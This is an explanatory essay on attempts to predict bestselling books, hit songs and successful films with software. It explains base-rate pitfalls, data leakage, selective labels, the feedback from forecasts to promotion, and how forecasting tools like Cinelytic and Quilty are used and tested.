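Only about 200 of the 55,000 new novels each year reach the bestseller lists, according to *Becoming Bestsellers*, a free sample of *The Bestseller Code* (2016) by Jodie Archer and Matthew Jockers. Archer, a former Penguin editor, and Jockers, who studied literature with computers at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, wanted to know whether software could recognise bestsellers from the text alone. According to *Supercomputer helps crack the code for bestselling books* (Washburn, 2016), a supercomputer extracted about 28,000 features from each of 4,500 novels, including word choice, sentence construction, topics and pacing. About 2,800 of these features helped distinguish bestsellers from other novels. The program learned from some of the novels and classified the rest. In tests that gave bestsellers and other novels equal weight, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 50%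 for guessing.

Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant who reviewed *The Bestseller Code* for Book Business, put the collection at just under 5,000 books, including just over 500 *New York Times* bestsellers. The rest were ebooks and traditionally published novels, and all the books were already on the market. Archer and Jockers released neither their code nor the titles, so outsiders cannot check which differences the program detected. If many of the ebooks were self-published, it could have scored well by distinguishing professionally edited books from the rest. It could also have identified a John Grisham bestseller by its similarity to his other novels, unless the researchers kept each author's books together when they divided the collection for training and testing.

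Still, successful novels plausibly share some features in their writing. Computer scientists at Stony Brook University reported predicting the success of published books from writing style with up to 84% accuracy, according to Inside Science's *Computer Algorithm Seeks To Crack Code Of Fiction Bestsellers* (2014). In *Letting Emotions Flow*, Maharjan, Kar and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to track the emotions through each book and achieved a weighted F1-score of 69%. An F1-score combines the share of a program's picks that are right with the share of true cases it finds, so it isn't directly comparable with an accuracy figure.

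In *Success in books*, Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues (2019) predicted sales from facts available before publication instead of the full text. They used BookScan data on 170,927 American hardcovers and tested their program on 9,702 published in 2015. The program used visits to the author's Wikipedia page, the author's earlier sales, the genre, the month of publication, topics from the publisher's one-paragraph description, and past sales of books from the same imprint (a brand within a publishing company). It predicted whether each new book would sell more or fewer copies than each book in the training data, then placed the new book at the sales level on which most of these comparisons agreed.

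AUC measures how well the forecasts separated books above a given sales level from those below it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new method scored 0.88 for fiction and 0.86 for non-fiction. A simple linear regression on the same facts scored 0.85 for both, so most of the accuracy came from the facts rather than the method. The new method was clearly better at estimating sales for the top fifth of books, which the regression underestimated.

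The program did well with famous authors. It forecast sales of about 96,000 copies for a Danielle Steel novel that sold about 110,000. But it forecast about 1,500 for Paula Hawkins's *The Girl on the Train*, which sold 1.3 million, and about 3,000 for Helen Macdonald's *H is for Hawk*, which sold 140,000. Publishers already expect Danielle Steel's books to sell, so predicting the other two successes would have been far more valuable to them.

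Imprint was the most important group of features in every genre, while topic, genre and month mattered little. This does not contradict *The Bestseller Code*, because a publisher's one-paragraph description contains much less than a novel. Wang and colleagues said the imprint mattered because the publisher "both pre-selects and advertises the book". Their program's prediction could therefore be right because the publisher chose well or spent heavily on promotion.

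### Why 80% accuracy can mean 2% correct picks

Suppose that 1 book in 200 is a bestseller, and a program correctly classifies 80% of bestsellers and 80% of other books. Among 10,000 books there are 50 bestsellers, and the program picks 40 of them. It also wrongly picks 20% of the other 9,950 books, which is 1,990. Of its 2,030 picks, 40 are bestsellers, or about 2%.

In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of bestsellers that the program recognises and t the share of other books that it correctly rejects, the share of correct picks is

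sb / (sb + (1 − t)(1 − b))

If 200 out of 55,000 novels are bestsellers, the figures Archer and Jockers gave, only about 1.4% of the program's picks would be bestsellers. For half the picks to be bestsellers in the first example, the program would have to correctly reject 99.6% of the other books while finding 80% of the bestsellers.

A 2% success rate is four times the rate from picking at random. It might help an editor decide which manuscripts to read first, but it would not justify printing 100,000 copies of each. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, since a program that never picked any book would be right 99.5% of the time.

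### Songs

Early results for music conflicted. In *Automatic Prediction of Hit Songs*, Dhanaraj and Logan used sound and lyrics to separate hits from other songs among 1,700 tracks, and did much better than chance. Pachet and Roy (2008), in *Hit Song Science Is Not Yet a Science*, then used a collection of 32,978 songs. A music-data company had labelled each song's popularity as low, medium or high, using hit charts and other records.

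The researchers trained one program on 49 standard measurements of the sound and another on measurements that Sony had developed for popular music. A third used labels that trained listeners had given each song, such as its mood and instruments. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Each is the lower of two F1-scores, one for the songs with the label being predicted and one for the songs without it.

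| Popularity label | Standard sound features | Sony's sound features | Listeners' labels | "Dumb" features | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 35 | 41 | 32 | 27 |
| Medium | 36 | 34 | 37 | 28 | 22 |
| High | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The same methods could recognise other things, such as a nostalgic mood, for which Sony's features scored 48, against 6 for guessing. Pachet and Roy's conclusion that the programs had learned practically nothing about popularity is true of the most popular songs but too strong for the other two groups, where the programs beat guessing by 8 to 15 points. Features that Pachet and Roy called "dumb" accounted for part of that advantage, so it seems possible to tell a little from the music itself about which songs will fail, but nothing about which will be big hits. This fits Music Lab, where failure was easier to predict than success and part of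 success was unpredictable for any outsider.

Researchers at the University of Bristol answered with a program that adjusted to changing tastes. They reported that it could tell British singles that reached the top five from those that peaked between 30 and 40. Leaving out the songs in between made the task easier. The result is also of limited use to a record company, because every song in the comparison had reached the charts.

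Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues (2018), in *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs*, counted any song that reached the British top 100 as a success. Their data covered more than 500,000 songs released between 1985 and 2015, with 18 features that software had estimated from the sound, such as danceability and mood. Of the programs trained on a single year of songs, the best used songs from 2013 and correctly classified 74% of the 2014 test songs. Programs trained on older songs generally did worse, which suggests that fashions change. Accuracy rose to 85% when the researchers added data on whether the artist had charted in the previous five years.

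Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because the test set contained 526 songs that had charted and 526 that had not. In the full data for 2014, only 526 of 14,118 songs (3.7%) had charted. If the program was equally accurate for both groups, about 10% of the hits it predicted from the full data would have been right when it used only the sound, and about 18% when it also used the artist's track record.

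Those estimates could be far off, because two programs with the same accuracy on a balanced test can make very different mistakes. For example, a rule could ignore the music and pick every song by an artist with a recent hit. Depending on the year, such artists made between 51% and 68% of the songs that charted, but no more than 2% of those that did not. The rule would score between 75% and 84% on a balanced test, which might be slightly worse than the program. Yet at least about half of its picks from the full 2014 data would have been hits, because it rarely picks songs that don't chart. Adding information about the sound may improve this rule, but 85% on a balanced test is not good evidence that it does.

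### The 97% result

*Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023) reported the highest accuracy figure for songs. The researchers played 24 recent songs to 33 people wearing heart-rate sensors. A streaming service had chosen the songs and classified 13 as hits, each with more than 700,000 streams, and 11 as flops. Commercial software used the heart data to estimate "immersion", a combination of attention and emotional response. The researchers averaged immersion over listeners who did not know the song, and measured how much of each song produced very low immersion.

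With these two measures, a simple statistical model correctly classified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops, or about 16 of the 24 songs. Labelling every song a hit would have been correct for 13. Because 24 songs are too few for machine learning, Merritt and colleagues then used software to generate 10,000 artificial songs whose measurements had the same averages and correlations as the real ones. They trained a more flexible program on half of the artificial songs and tested it on the other half, where it classified 97% correctly.

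Researchers at Princeton University showed that this test was invalid because of a common mistake called data leakage, in which information about the test data gets into the training data. The thousands of artificial songs in both halves were all based on the same 24 real ones. The program classified each song almost entirely by finding the most similar songs in the training data, and there was nearly always a close match.

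Researchers at Princeton University corrected the mistake by separating the training and test songs before generating any artificial data. Accuracy fell to little better than random guessing. They also found that the artificial data could produce 100% accuracy, which confirms that the original test meant little.

Merritt and colleagues tested their program on the real songs and it got 23 of them right, but they had generated the training data from those same songs. They acknowledged that they had no other songs to test it on and that the program might have fitted its data too closely. Heart rate may still contain some information about a song's prospects, but the experiment is much too small to show whether it does.

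### Films

In *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (2025), Agah, Kim and colleagues tested language models at Comcast, an American cable and entertainment company. They asked three versions of Meta's Llama to rank newly released films by future popularity on Comcast's platform. The most detailed prompts included each film's genre, synopsis, cast, crew and awards. The films came out 6 to 12 months after the models' training data ended, so that data could not include how popular they became.

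The baseline was BERT, an older and much smaller language model. It ranked films by how closely their descriptions resembled those of the 100 titles that had recently been most popular. The largest Llama model put the most popular film first 28% more often than BERT did. That figure is relative to BERT's accuracy, which was twice that of random ordering, so Llama was about 2.6 times as accurate as random ordering. For a list of 20 films, random ordering would put the most popular film first 5% of the time, BERT 10% and Llama about 13%.

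Another version of BERT, which used only the synopsis, was about 2.7 times as good as random choice at picking the top film. The large Llama model therefore seems to have had no advantage on that task, though it was better than either version of BERT at finding the three most popular films. These Llama models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current software could do.

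*Predicting Movie Success with Multi-Task Learning* (Xie, 2025) reported a much higher accuracy, 96.2% for 5,840 films. The inputs included each film's budget, an analysis of about 300,000 audience reviews from IMDb, and measures of how interest in the film spread. Audiences write most reviews after a film opens, so a studio could not have used them to decide whether to make it. Accuracy was 73% without the review data, and 78% without either the review data or the measures of spreading interest. Xie's other figures imply that about 30% of the films counted as successes, so predicting that every film would fail would have been about 70% accurate.

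Cinelytic, which sells forecasting software to film companies, reported about 94% accuracy for 2025. This figure is for total annual cinema takings in the United States and Canada, not for individual films (Advanced Television, *Forecast*, 2026). The total was roughly $8.6 billion, 1% more than in 2024, so using the 2024 total as the forecast would have been about 99% accurate.

A forecast of the total can also be good when the forecasts for individual films are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If 70 films earned the same amount and a forecaster was typically 50% too high or too low on each, the forecast of the total would typically be only about 6% off, provided the errors were independent. Cinelytic's forecast for 2026 is a better test because it predicted an 11% rise, to $9.6 billion.

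The company also claims more than 88% accuracy for individual titles in 80 territories, according to Advanced Television's *The Cinelytic Group upgrades Cinelytic platform* (2026). The announcement does not define accuracy. The figure could mean an average error of 12% on films that were not used to develop the software, which would be impressive, or it could mean that 88% of films fell within a broad range or in the right one of a few categories. The announcement also does not describe the test films or compare the results with those of a simpler forecast. The software's inputs include a film's budget and the size of its release.

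### Why an accurate program may have no foresight

Studios usually spend more on films that they expect to do well, so a film's budget already reflects a forecast. A program that uses the budget can therefore predict well just by repeating the studio's forecast. The same is true of a program that uses a novel's advance or print run. To find out whether the program adds anything, researchers could compare it with a forecast from the budget alone. Even if it does better, it may not help a studio decide how much to spend. Films that open in 4,000 cinemas earn more than those that open in 400, but a studio cannot infer from this what a particular small film would earn in 4,000.

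Accuracy can also come from promotion even when the program has no data on budgets, just as promotion made the publisher of 200 equally good novels look perceptive. *The Bestseller Code* could not have influenced the sales of novels published before it, but editors' forecasts did. If editors gave legal thrillers large campaigns, a program would learn that legal thrillers sell, but not whether this is because readers prefer them or because publishers promote them more.

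The problem gets worse when a company acts on the program's forecasts. Agah and colleagues suggested that editors could use their rankings to promote films that would otherwise go unnoticed. That promotion would improve the program's record even if the program had become no better at forecasting.

Rejected projects create a different problem, known as selective labels. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, publishes 100 and makes a profit on 35. A program might give high scores to nearly all of the 35 and low scores to the other 65. But the publisher's records would be the same whether 20 or 300 of the 900 rejected manuscripts would have made a profit, so nobody can calculate from the published ones alone how often the program is right about the rejected ones.

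The missing outcomes can also make a program's predictions less accurate. For example, an editor might reject most first novels but accept a few after meeting each author and being very impressed, and those few might do well. A program with no data on the meetings may then rate first novels as a good investment and recommend the ones that the editor was right to reject.

All the books in these studies had found a publisher or appeared as ebooks. Wang and colleagues further limited their data to the 10,000 bestselling books from each month. They had good reasons to leave out obscure titles, but their results therefore do not show how the program would do with everything an editor receives. Occasionally a rejected book is published later, as Marie Kondo's was, but such books are not a fair sample of rejected manuscripts because a second publisher saw merit in them.

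### Publishing rejected books at random

A publisher could test a program that predicts bestsellers by publishing some of the manuscripts the publisher had rejected. The program would first score all the rejected manuscripts. Researchers would then draw 50 at random from those with high scores and 50 from those with low scores. All 100 books would get the same print run, marketing budget and space in shops. The researchers would keep the scores secret so that the staff promoting the books could not try harder for those with high scores.

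Suppose that 15 of the 50 high-scoring books make a profit, compared with 5 of the 50 low-scoring ones. Both groups received the same promotion, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 20 percentage points, so the result is good evidence that the program can predict which books will make a profit. If 10 books in each group made a profit, there would be no evidence of this, however accurate the program had been with books that the publisher accepted.

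With another 100 rejected manuscripts, the publisher could also measure the effect of promotion by giving 50 high-scoring and 50 low-scoring books a full campaign. The results might look like this:

| Program's score | Profitable with ordinary promotion | Profitable with a full campaign |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15 of 50 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Low | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

A publisher that trusted the program would give full campaigns only to the high-scoring books. Half of these would make a profit, compared with a tenth of the low-scoring ones, and the program would seem to account for the whole gap of 40 percentage points. The table shows that half of the gap comes from the program's ability to identify more promising books and half from promotion. It also shows that a full campaign helps low-scoring books as much as high-scoring ones.

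This test is expensive, and it works better for modest success than for bestsellers. In the base-rate example, about 2% of the high-scoring books and 0.1% of the low-scoring ones were bestsellers. A publisher would need roughly 500 books in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A film studio could not afford anything similar. Paramount's films of 2025 cost an average of $91.2 million each, and at that average, making even 100 rejected films would cost more than $9 billion.

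Streaming services could run such a test much more cheaply by giving randomly chosen new songs equal places on a playlist. A publisher could keep its expected losses small by testing only manuscripts it had narrowly rejected. This narrower test would show whether the program can improve close decisions, but not whether it can find a bestseller among manuscripts that every editor disliked.

### What ordinary records can reveal

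Companies that will not run such experiments may still be able to learn from their records how a forecast affects the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when ordinary data are enough to estimate this effect. Estimating it is difficult because a program usually gives the same forecast to any two works with the same features, so the data don't show what would have happened to either under a different forecast.

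Suppose a program scores an author's fame as x and always forecasts sales of 2x, and actual sales are always 5x. Fame might account for all the sales, with the forecast having no effect. Or fame might account for only x, and the publisher's response to the forecast might account for the other 4x. Both explanations fit every book, so data on more books of the same kind would not show which is right.

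Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identified three situations in which researchers can separate the two effects. In the first, forecasts vary partly at random, so similar books receive different forecasts by chance. In the second, the forecast depends on a book's features in a more complicated way than sales directly do, and researchers can use the extra variation in a similar way. In the third, the program gives only a few possible answers, such as "promote" or "do not promote", so two nearly identical books may fall on opposite sides of a threshold and receive different treatment.

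In these situations, an ordinary learning program can estimate the effect if its inputs include the original forecast as well as the book's features. Companies therefore must record every forecast and know what went into it, which is easier when the forecast came from software than from an editor who may have been swayed by liking the author. Unless the variation is random, the estimate depends on assumptions about how features such as fame affect sales, and it may not be possible to confirm those assumptions from the data.

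The method also needs outcomes for works with forecasts on both sides of the threshold. Researchers can compare sales if books with low forecasts are published with small campaigns. If the publisher rejects those books instead, it would have to publish some of them anyway to find out how they would have sold.

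## How forecasts decide which works get made

Film studios forecast a project's takings long before filming starts. They use the forecast to set the budget, choose the cast and plan the release, all of which affect the takings. The public evidence on how studios do this is more limited than the court record on publishers, and much of it comes from companies that sell forecasting software.

### From comparable titles to opening weekend

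A film forecast often starts with comparable titles, as in publishing. Suppose a producer has the script of a thriller and picks three earlier films that resemble it, which took $20 million, $50 million and $110 million. The producer considers the first film the closest match and gives the three films weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forecast is then

0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 110 = $47 million

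Different films or weights would give a different forecast, and a producer who loves the script will be tempted to give more weight to the $110 million film. But an average is never higher than its highest value, so no choice of weights can produce a forecast above $110 million. The method therefore cannot predict that a film will earn more than every film it is compared with.

Next, someone has to decide how much to spend. In *No, A.I. isn't deciding which movies to green-light* (Reilly, 2020), Tobias Queisser, chief executive of the forecasting company Cinelytic, says that after adding an actor or a director to the script, a producer has to find out whether the package is worth $10 million, $50 million or $100 million. The forecast can first change the takings at this point, because a larger budget pays for a longer shoot, better effects and more famous actors, which may attract a larger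 audience. A very low forecast may end the project.

Forecasts also influence casting. Cinelytic has a database of 550,000 actors, writers, directors and producers, and gives actors an economic score based on how their films have performed. A producer can enter several possible casts and compare the forecasts for Europe, Asia and North America. But an actor who starred in a heavily advertised film may get credit for ticket sales that the advertising produced. A higher score then helps the actor get the lead in another heavily advertised film. Casting directors who go by past box office make the same mistake, so the software could strengthen this cumulative advantage but would not have created it.

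A forecast can also affect the result when the studio plans the release. Before *Joker* was complete, Cinelytic forecast that it would most likely open in 3,600 theatres and make $130 million. Critics then praised the film at the Toronto festival, and Cinelytic ran the numbers again with 4,300 theatres, which raised the forecast to $270 million. If takings had grown only in proportion to the number of theatres, the new forecast would have been about $155 million. The remaining $115 million may reflect the good reviews. It may also reflect the studio's confidence, which entered the forecast through the wider release plan.

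A studio can also respond to bad news by cutting promotion, as Reilly points out. This may make sense even if it helps the film fail. If another $20 million of advertising would bring in only $10 million, the studio is better off without it, although fewer people will see the film. A self-fulfilling forecast of failure costs the studio money only when the advertising would have paid for itself.

Two studios that start from different comparable titles could therefore make very different films from the same script, and each could correctly forecast its own film's result.

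### Models that read scripts

The most detailed public accounts of script forecasting come from academic research. Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang (2007), in *From Story Line to Box Office*, trained a program to forecast a film's return on investment from its plot. They used 281 films and long plot summaries that viewers had posted online. A studio that used the program's forecasts to choose among films held out of the training data would have earned a better return.

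In *Assessing Box Office Performance Using Movie Scripts* (2014), the same three researchers forecast a film's revenue from the script itself and its estimated budget. Their program automates the search for comparable titles by measuring how similar two scripts are in genre, content and wording, and it gives more weight to earlier films with more similar scripts. Its squared error was 29% lower than that of the methods they compared it with, so its typical error was about 16% smaller. That would be useful to a studio, but somebody had already approved every film in the test, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

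Several companies have sold forecasts of this kind. Huddleston (2017), in *A Computer Is Deciding What Movies You're Going to Watch Next*, lists Epagogix, founded in Britain in 2003, along with ScriptBook, Pilot and the Israeli start-up Vault. According to Malcolm Gladwell's *The Formula* (2006), a studio gave Epagogix the scripts of nine unreleased films, and the company's forecasts were good for six. The article names neither the studio nor the films, so readers cannot check the result. Epagogix also advised on how to change a script to raise its forecast. A studio that took this advice would use the forecast to shape the story as well as to choose it.

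ScriptBook, a Belgian company, made a more specific claim. Variety reported in 2018 that its founder, Nadira Azermai, had tested the software on 62 films that Sony released between 2015 and 2017. The software would have rejected 22 of the 32 that lost money. That result means little without knowing how many of the 30 profitable films it would also have rejected. If it had rejected 20 of those, it would have done hardly better than rejecting films at random at the same rate. A test on old films also doesn't show that Sony used the software to make a decision.

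Vault's forecasts depended partly on decisions others had already made. Its software could work from a screenplay or a trailer, and the company had trained it on 30 years of box-office takings, budgets, casting and audience data. For the summer of 2017, Vault published opening-weekend forecasts together with the number of screens, such as $21.58 million for *Baywatch* on 3,500 screens. Such a forecast can help a cinema owner or a competitor, but is less helpful to a studio that has yet to choose the number of screens.

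### What Warner Bros. bought in 2020

In January 2020, Warner Bros. became the best-known customer of Cinelytic. Cinelytic's announcement said that Warner Bros. Pictures International would use its software to inform decisions about "content and talent valuation to support release strategies", which meant helping the division estimate what a film or an actor was worth when it planned releases. Several headlines suggested instead that software would now choose the studio's films.

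Cinelytic said its software would help drive film studios' greenlight decisions, according to socalTECH's *AI Startup Gets Win With Warner Bros. For Greenlighting Films* (2020). Quartz reported that The Hollywood Reporter had also written that the software would guide decisions at the greenlight stage. But Candice McDonough, who ran communications for Warner's cinema releases, told Quartz that Warner's deal with Cinelytic had "absolutely nothing to do with creative decisions". She said it covered only the international division, which markets and distributes films outside North America.

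Tonis Kiis, a senior vice president in Warner's international division, had encouraged the broader reading. Cinelytic quoted him as saying that the company made tough decisions every day that affect "what—and how—we produce and deliver films". This could refer to greenlighting, or it could be a general remark typical of press releases.

McDonough's account is more credible on the scope of the contract because it is specific and matches the announcement's description of the customer. It does not fully settle whether the software influenced greenlighting. Quartz notes that before a distributor approves a film, its staff project the film's potential earnings and the best way to release it. If an international division uses software to estimate foreign takings and passes on the estimate, the software may affect the decision even if no one in the greenlight meeting uses it. Whether this happened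 at Warner is unknown. None of these accounts names a film that the company made or rejected because of a Cinelytic forecast.

By early 2020 Cinelytic's customers also included Sony and STX Entertainment. Huddleston reported that Legendary Pictures had its own analytics team, which helped plan marketing. So there is good evidence that studios buy forecasts and use data to sell films, but much weaker evidence that script software decides which films they make. Vendors benefit when people confuse the two, while studios have a reason to play down the role of software when talking to writers and directors.

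Cinelytic's position has also shifted. Queisser told Reilly in 2020 that the company did not believe an algorithm could read a script and tell whether the story was good. By September 2025, Cinelytic (2025) was advertising Callaia and ScriptSense, which both analyse scripts. The company may have changed its mind because language models had improved so much. The launch of these products is evidence of what Cinelytic hopes to sell, but it is little evidence of how customers use them.

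### TheWrap's test of Quilty

Anyone can pay Quilty, a start-up that launched in 2026, $49.99 to assess a script. Its software suggests a budget, a cast and a director, and gives a score out of 100 that combines story, commercial viability, cultural resonance and ease of production. TheWrap, a Hollywood news site, tried it on the scripts of four films whose results were already known.

| Script | Quilty score | Suggested budget | Actual budget | Break-even target | Actual gross |
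|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Christy* | 71 | $12 million | $15 million | $40 million | $2.3 million |
| *Barbie* | 70 | $145 million | $130–145 million | $590 million | $1.44 billion |
| *Sinners* | 69 | $65 million | $100 million | $195 million | $369 million |
| *Die Hard* | 63 | $120 million | $28 million (in 1988) | $350 million | Over $140 million (in 1988) |

Quilty gave the first three scripts a "conditional green light" and rated *Die Hard* as needing further development. It gave its highest score to *Christy*, a boxing drama that had one of the worst openings of any wide release. TheWrap concluded that Quilty lacked human intuition.

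The scores do not support such a firm conclusion. TheWrap chose the four scripts informally and included *Christy* because the film had failed so badly. If the scores had been random, *Christy* would still have had a one in four chance of coming first. Only two points separate the three recent films, and the score was not a forecast of takings alone. The ratings for commercial viability are more relevant, and they look no better, with 61 for *Christy* and 57 for *Barbie*. Even so, a good script can become a film that few people go to see. Black Bear produced and distributed *Christy* independently, and the test cannot show how the same script would have done with a major studio's campaign.

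*Die Hard* was at a particular disadvantage because Quilty assessed all four films as 2027 or 2028 releases. One of the founders also told TheWrap that the software strips out identifying information so that reviews and box-office results cannot influence the assessment. The script of *Barbie* is probably hard to disguise, but if the software had recognised the film and used that information, it would presumably have rated the film's commercial prospects above those of *Christy*.

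Quilty's suggested budgets look more sensible than its scores. The budgets for the three recent films are in the same order as their takings, and *Barbie*'s is 12 times *Christy*'s. A studio that followed them would have spent heavily on *Barbie* and little on *Christy*, regardless of the scores. This might only mean that the software can identify scripts that would be expensive to film, since a film set in Barbie's world needs more elaborate sets than one about a boxer. TheWrap also found Quilty more useful for budgets and production problems than for creative advice.

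The budget for *Sinners* shows why such advice is hard to evaluate once a studio has taken it. Quilty suggested $65 million for Ryan Coogler's vampire film, $35 million less than Warner Bros. spent. Cinemas keep roughly half of the ticket price, so if we ignore other income, the saving would have been worthwhile only if it reduced the gross by less than about $70 million. Nobody knows whether it would have. Suppose Warner had made the cheaper film and it had grossed $200 million. The advice would have looked good, because that is just above Quilty's break-even target of $195 million, and the studio would never have learned that a more expensive version could gross $369 million.

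Quilty's notes on the writing could also change a film before any studio sees it, because the company sells to writers as well as producers. Its report on *Sinners*, whose script had already won an Oscar, criticised "clunky dialogue" and predicted that the script would need heavy rewrites to avoid a backlash in 2028. Adam Chitwood, TheWrap's executive editor, said the software had mistaken the specificity of Coogler's writing for bad dialogue. An established director can ignore such a report, but a beginner who hopes for a better score may well remove whatever it criticises.

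### Making a film 20 times

David Ellison runs Skydance, which now owns Paramount and Warner Bros. At a finance conference in March 2026, he suggested that a studio could use AI differently, by making many versions of a film and testing them on audiences. He said the stories will be better "if you can make the movie 15 times, 20 times" and get feedback from the audience (Barmack, 2026, *David Ellison's AI Plan*).

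Showing people different versions of a film would avoid a weakness of forecasts based on comparable titles, because people would react to the film itself. If the studio showed each version to a randomly chosen group, it could use differences between the groups' scores to estimate how changing the ending or the lead actor affects the response. Records of finished films rarely allow this comparison, since each film usually has one ending and one cast.

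Choosing the winner would introduce a new error, however. Suppose a studio tests 20 equally good versions. Each would score 70 points on average, but chance differences between the test groups give the scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will then be about 79 on average. The studio might believe it had found a much better version and increase the marketing budget. If the film then did well because of the extra marketing, its success would seem to confirm the test. Testing the winning version again with a new audience would show whether its high score was due to chance.

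Even a perfect test would measure only a film's appeal, in the sense used for the songs in Music Lab. The film's takings also depend on reviews, competitors and word of mouth. All 20 versions would also come from a project the studio had already decided to develop, so the studio could use the tests to improve that film but would learn nothing about the scripts it had turned down.

Ellison's remarks describe an ambition, and it's unclear how much of it Skydance has achieved. The company declined to comment to Barmack, who expects AI to change the back office first because Skydance has $80 billion of debt. In November 2026 Ellison told investors that AI might be "the biggest creative unlock in modern history" but would never replace artists, according to GamesRadar+'s *After ousting James Gunn, Skydance boss says AI could become*. GamesRadar+ added that nobody outside the company knew how much,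 if at all, its coming projects would use AI.

He has also argued that cheaper production would lead to more original films. InternetUA's *Гендиректор Paramount Skydance* (2026) reports his example of *The Terminator*, which he says cost $4 million to make and would now cost $60 million to $70 million to recreate shot by shot. If AI reduced that cost, studios could afford to take risks on stories they now turn down. This is plausible, though a studio with heavy debts might keep the savings.

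### Do forecasts make films and books more alike?

Executives need forecasts partly to defend their choices. In *"All Hits Are Flukes"*, Bielby and Bielby (1994) studied how American television networks presented the series they were developing for the 1991–92 season. Programmers could not know which series would succeed, but they had to justify their decisions to advertisers, local stations and others. They did so by pointing to a show's genre, its makers' reputations and its resemblance to earlier hits.

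A series with no obvious precedent is harder to defend in this way, even if the programmer thinks it is the best option. If it fails, people will ask why the network took the risk, whereas a failed imitation of a hit looks like bad luck. Forecasts based on comparable titles support the same argument with a number. They could narrow the range of works that get made even if they were just as accurate for unusual projects, because executives feel safer relying on a forecast based on well-known films.

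Zack Stentz, who co-wrote *Thor*, made a similar objection to the Warner deal. According to Quartz, he argued that the Marvel films might not exist if executives had not taken a chance on an idea that looked extremely risky on the data. The example is persuasive but one-sided, because a fair test would have to count both memorable successes like *Iron Man* and the forgotten risky ideas that failed as the data suggested they would.

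Queisser argues that forecasts can help unusual films. Cinelytic uses only the last three to five years of results, which include successes such as *Moonlight*, *Crazy Rich Asians* and *Parasite*. In his view, this removes an old prejudice that films by women or with diverse casts will not sell. "Data doesn't discriminate," he told Reilly. An executive who believes in a project can also back it when the software predicts that success is unlikely but possible.

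Recent data can correct a belief that was never true or has gone out of date, but they still include the effects of recent decisions. If studios have given films by women smaller budgets and fewer theatres over the last five years, those films will have earned less, and a program may predict that new films by women will also earn less. The software can adjust for budgets and theatre numbers, but only if enough similar films had large budgets and wide releases. Using fewer years makes this harder because it leaves fewer films to learn from. Queisser's claim is therefore more convincing for kinds of films that studios have recently backed well than for kinds they have neglected.

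Relying on forecasts can also keep some of the best works from being released. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018), Aguiar and Waldfogel studied recorded music between 2000 and 2008, when digital technology made releasing music much cheaper and the number of new products tripled. If record companies could predict appeal perfectly, they would already have been releasing the best music, and the additional releases would all have been less appealing than the existing ones. Because record companies predict poorly, some of the additional releases were among the best.

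Suppose a label has 30 albums to choose from, three of which would be hits. With perfect foresight, it could release ten albums, including all three hits, and lose very little by dropping the other 20. With ordinary foresight, its ten favourites might each have a 15% chance of success and the other 20 a 7.5% chance each. Each group would then produce 1.5 hits on average. Releasing all 30 albums would double the average number of hits, even though the label was right that its favourites had better prospects.

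Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that the growth in new music benefited listeners more than ten times as much as it would have if appeal had been predictable. The figure depends on their model of what the industry could foresee, but the reasoning behind it is strong. That reasoning applies less well to films, because 20 more films cost far more than 20 more albums. Hiru News reports that Paramount increased its releases from eight films in 2025 to 15 in 2026, and warns that a larger slate does not necessarily bring in more revenue. It also quotes Ellison as writing that "nobody can dictate what audiences will love". If he is right, releasing more films is a reasonable way to find hits, as long as the average film does not lose too much money.

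In *Digitization, Prediction, and Market Efficiency*, Peukert and Reimers (2022) found that better information can make investment more accurate. They examined about 50,000 book deals over more than ten years, during which self-publishing and online sales gave publishers much more information about what readers wanted. Digitization affected some kinds of books sooner and more strongly than others, so they could compare how deals changed. Where it had more effect, payments to authors came to match the books' later success more closely. Accuracy improved more at publishers that invested more in data analysis. Peukert and Reimers estimated that this improvement was worth 10% to 18% of what publishers spent on book deals.

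Promotion could also explain why payments came to match success more closely. Publishers promote books with large advances more heavily, and if they had begun to tie promotion more closely to advances, payments would have matched sales better even if publishers' forecasts had not improved. To explain the results, this change would have had to occur mainly for the kinds of books that digitization affected most. That is possible, but better information seems the simpler explanation. The researchers also found that changes in demand or in authors' bargaining power could not fully account for the results.

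Self-publishing can help overlooked writers because it gives publishers evidence about a particular book, which a forecast from comparable titles cannot do. A novel that every editor rejected can find readers online, and publishers can see those sales. The effect of forecasting on variety therefore probably depends on the data. Forecasts based only on earlier, heavily promoted works tend to favour similar works, while small releases can provide evidence in favour of something unusual. In the image markets, popularity counts made pictures more alike, but everyone could still make a new picture for free.

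### When competitors use the same software

A forecasting program could also reduce variety when several companies use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed this problem for employers choosing between job applicants. They proved that a more accurate algorithm can leave employers worse off on average when all of them adopt it, even though each has good reason to.

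The same reasoning applies to studios. Suppose two studios each choose one script from a pool of three, only one of which would become a hit. They pick in random order. Each studio has its own readers, who rank the future hit first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, independently of the other studio's readers. Forecasting software is more accurate, at 70%, 15% and 15%, but it gives both studios the same ranking.

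If both studios rely on their readers, the first to choose picks the hit 60% of the time. When it picks another script, the second studio chooses between the hit and one other script, and picks the hit 70% of the time. Its readers rank the hit first in 60% of cases and second in 20%, and in half of that 20% the script they preferred has already been taken. The chance that one of the studios makes the hit is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. If both use the software, they take the top two scripts on the same list, and the hit is one of them 70% + 15% = 85% of the time.

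| How the studios choose | Each studio's chance of getting the hit | Chance that somebody makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own readers | 44% | 88% |
| One uses the software | 50.5% with software, 40.5% with readers | 91% |
| Both use the software | 42.5% | 85% |

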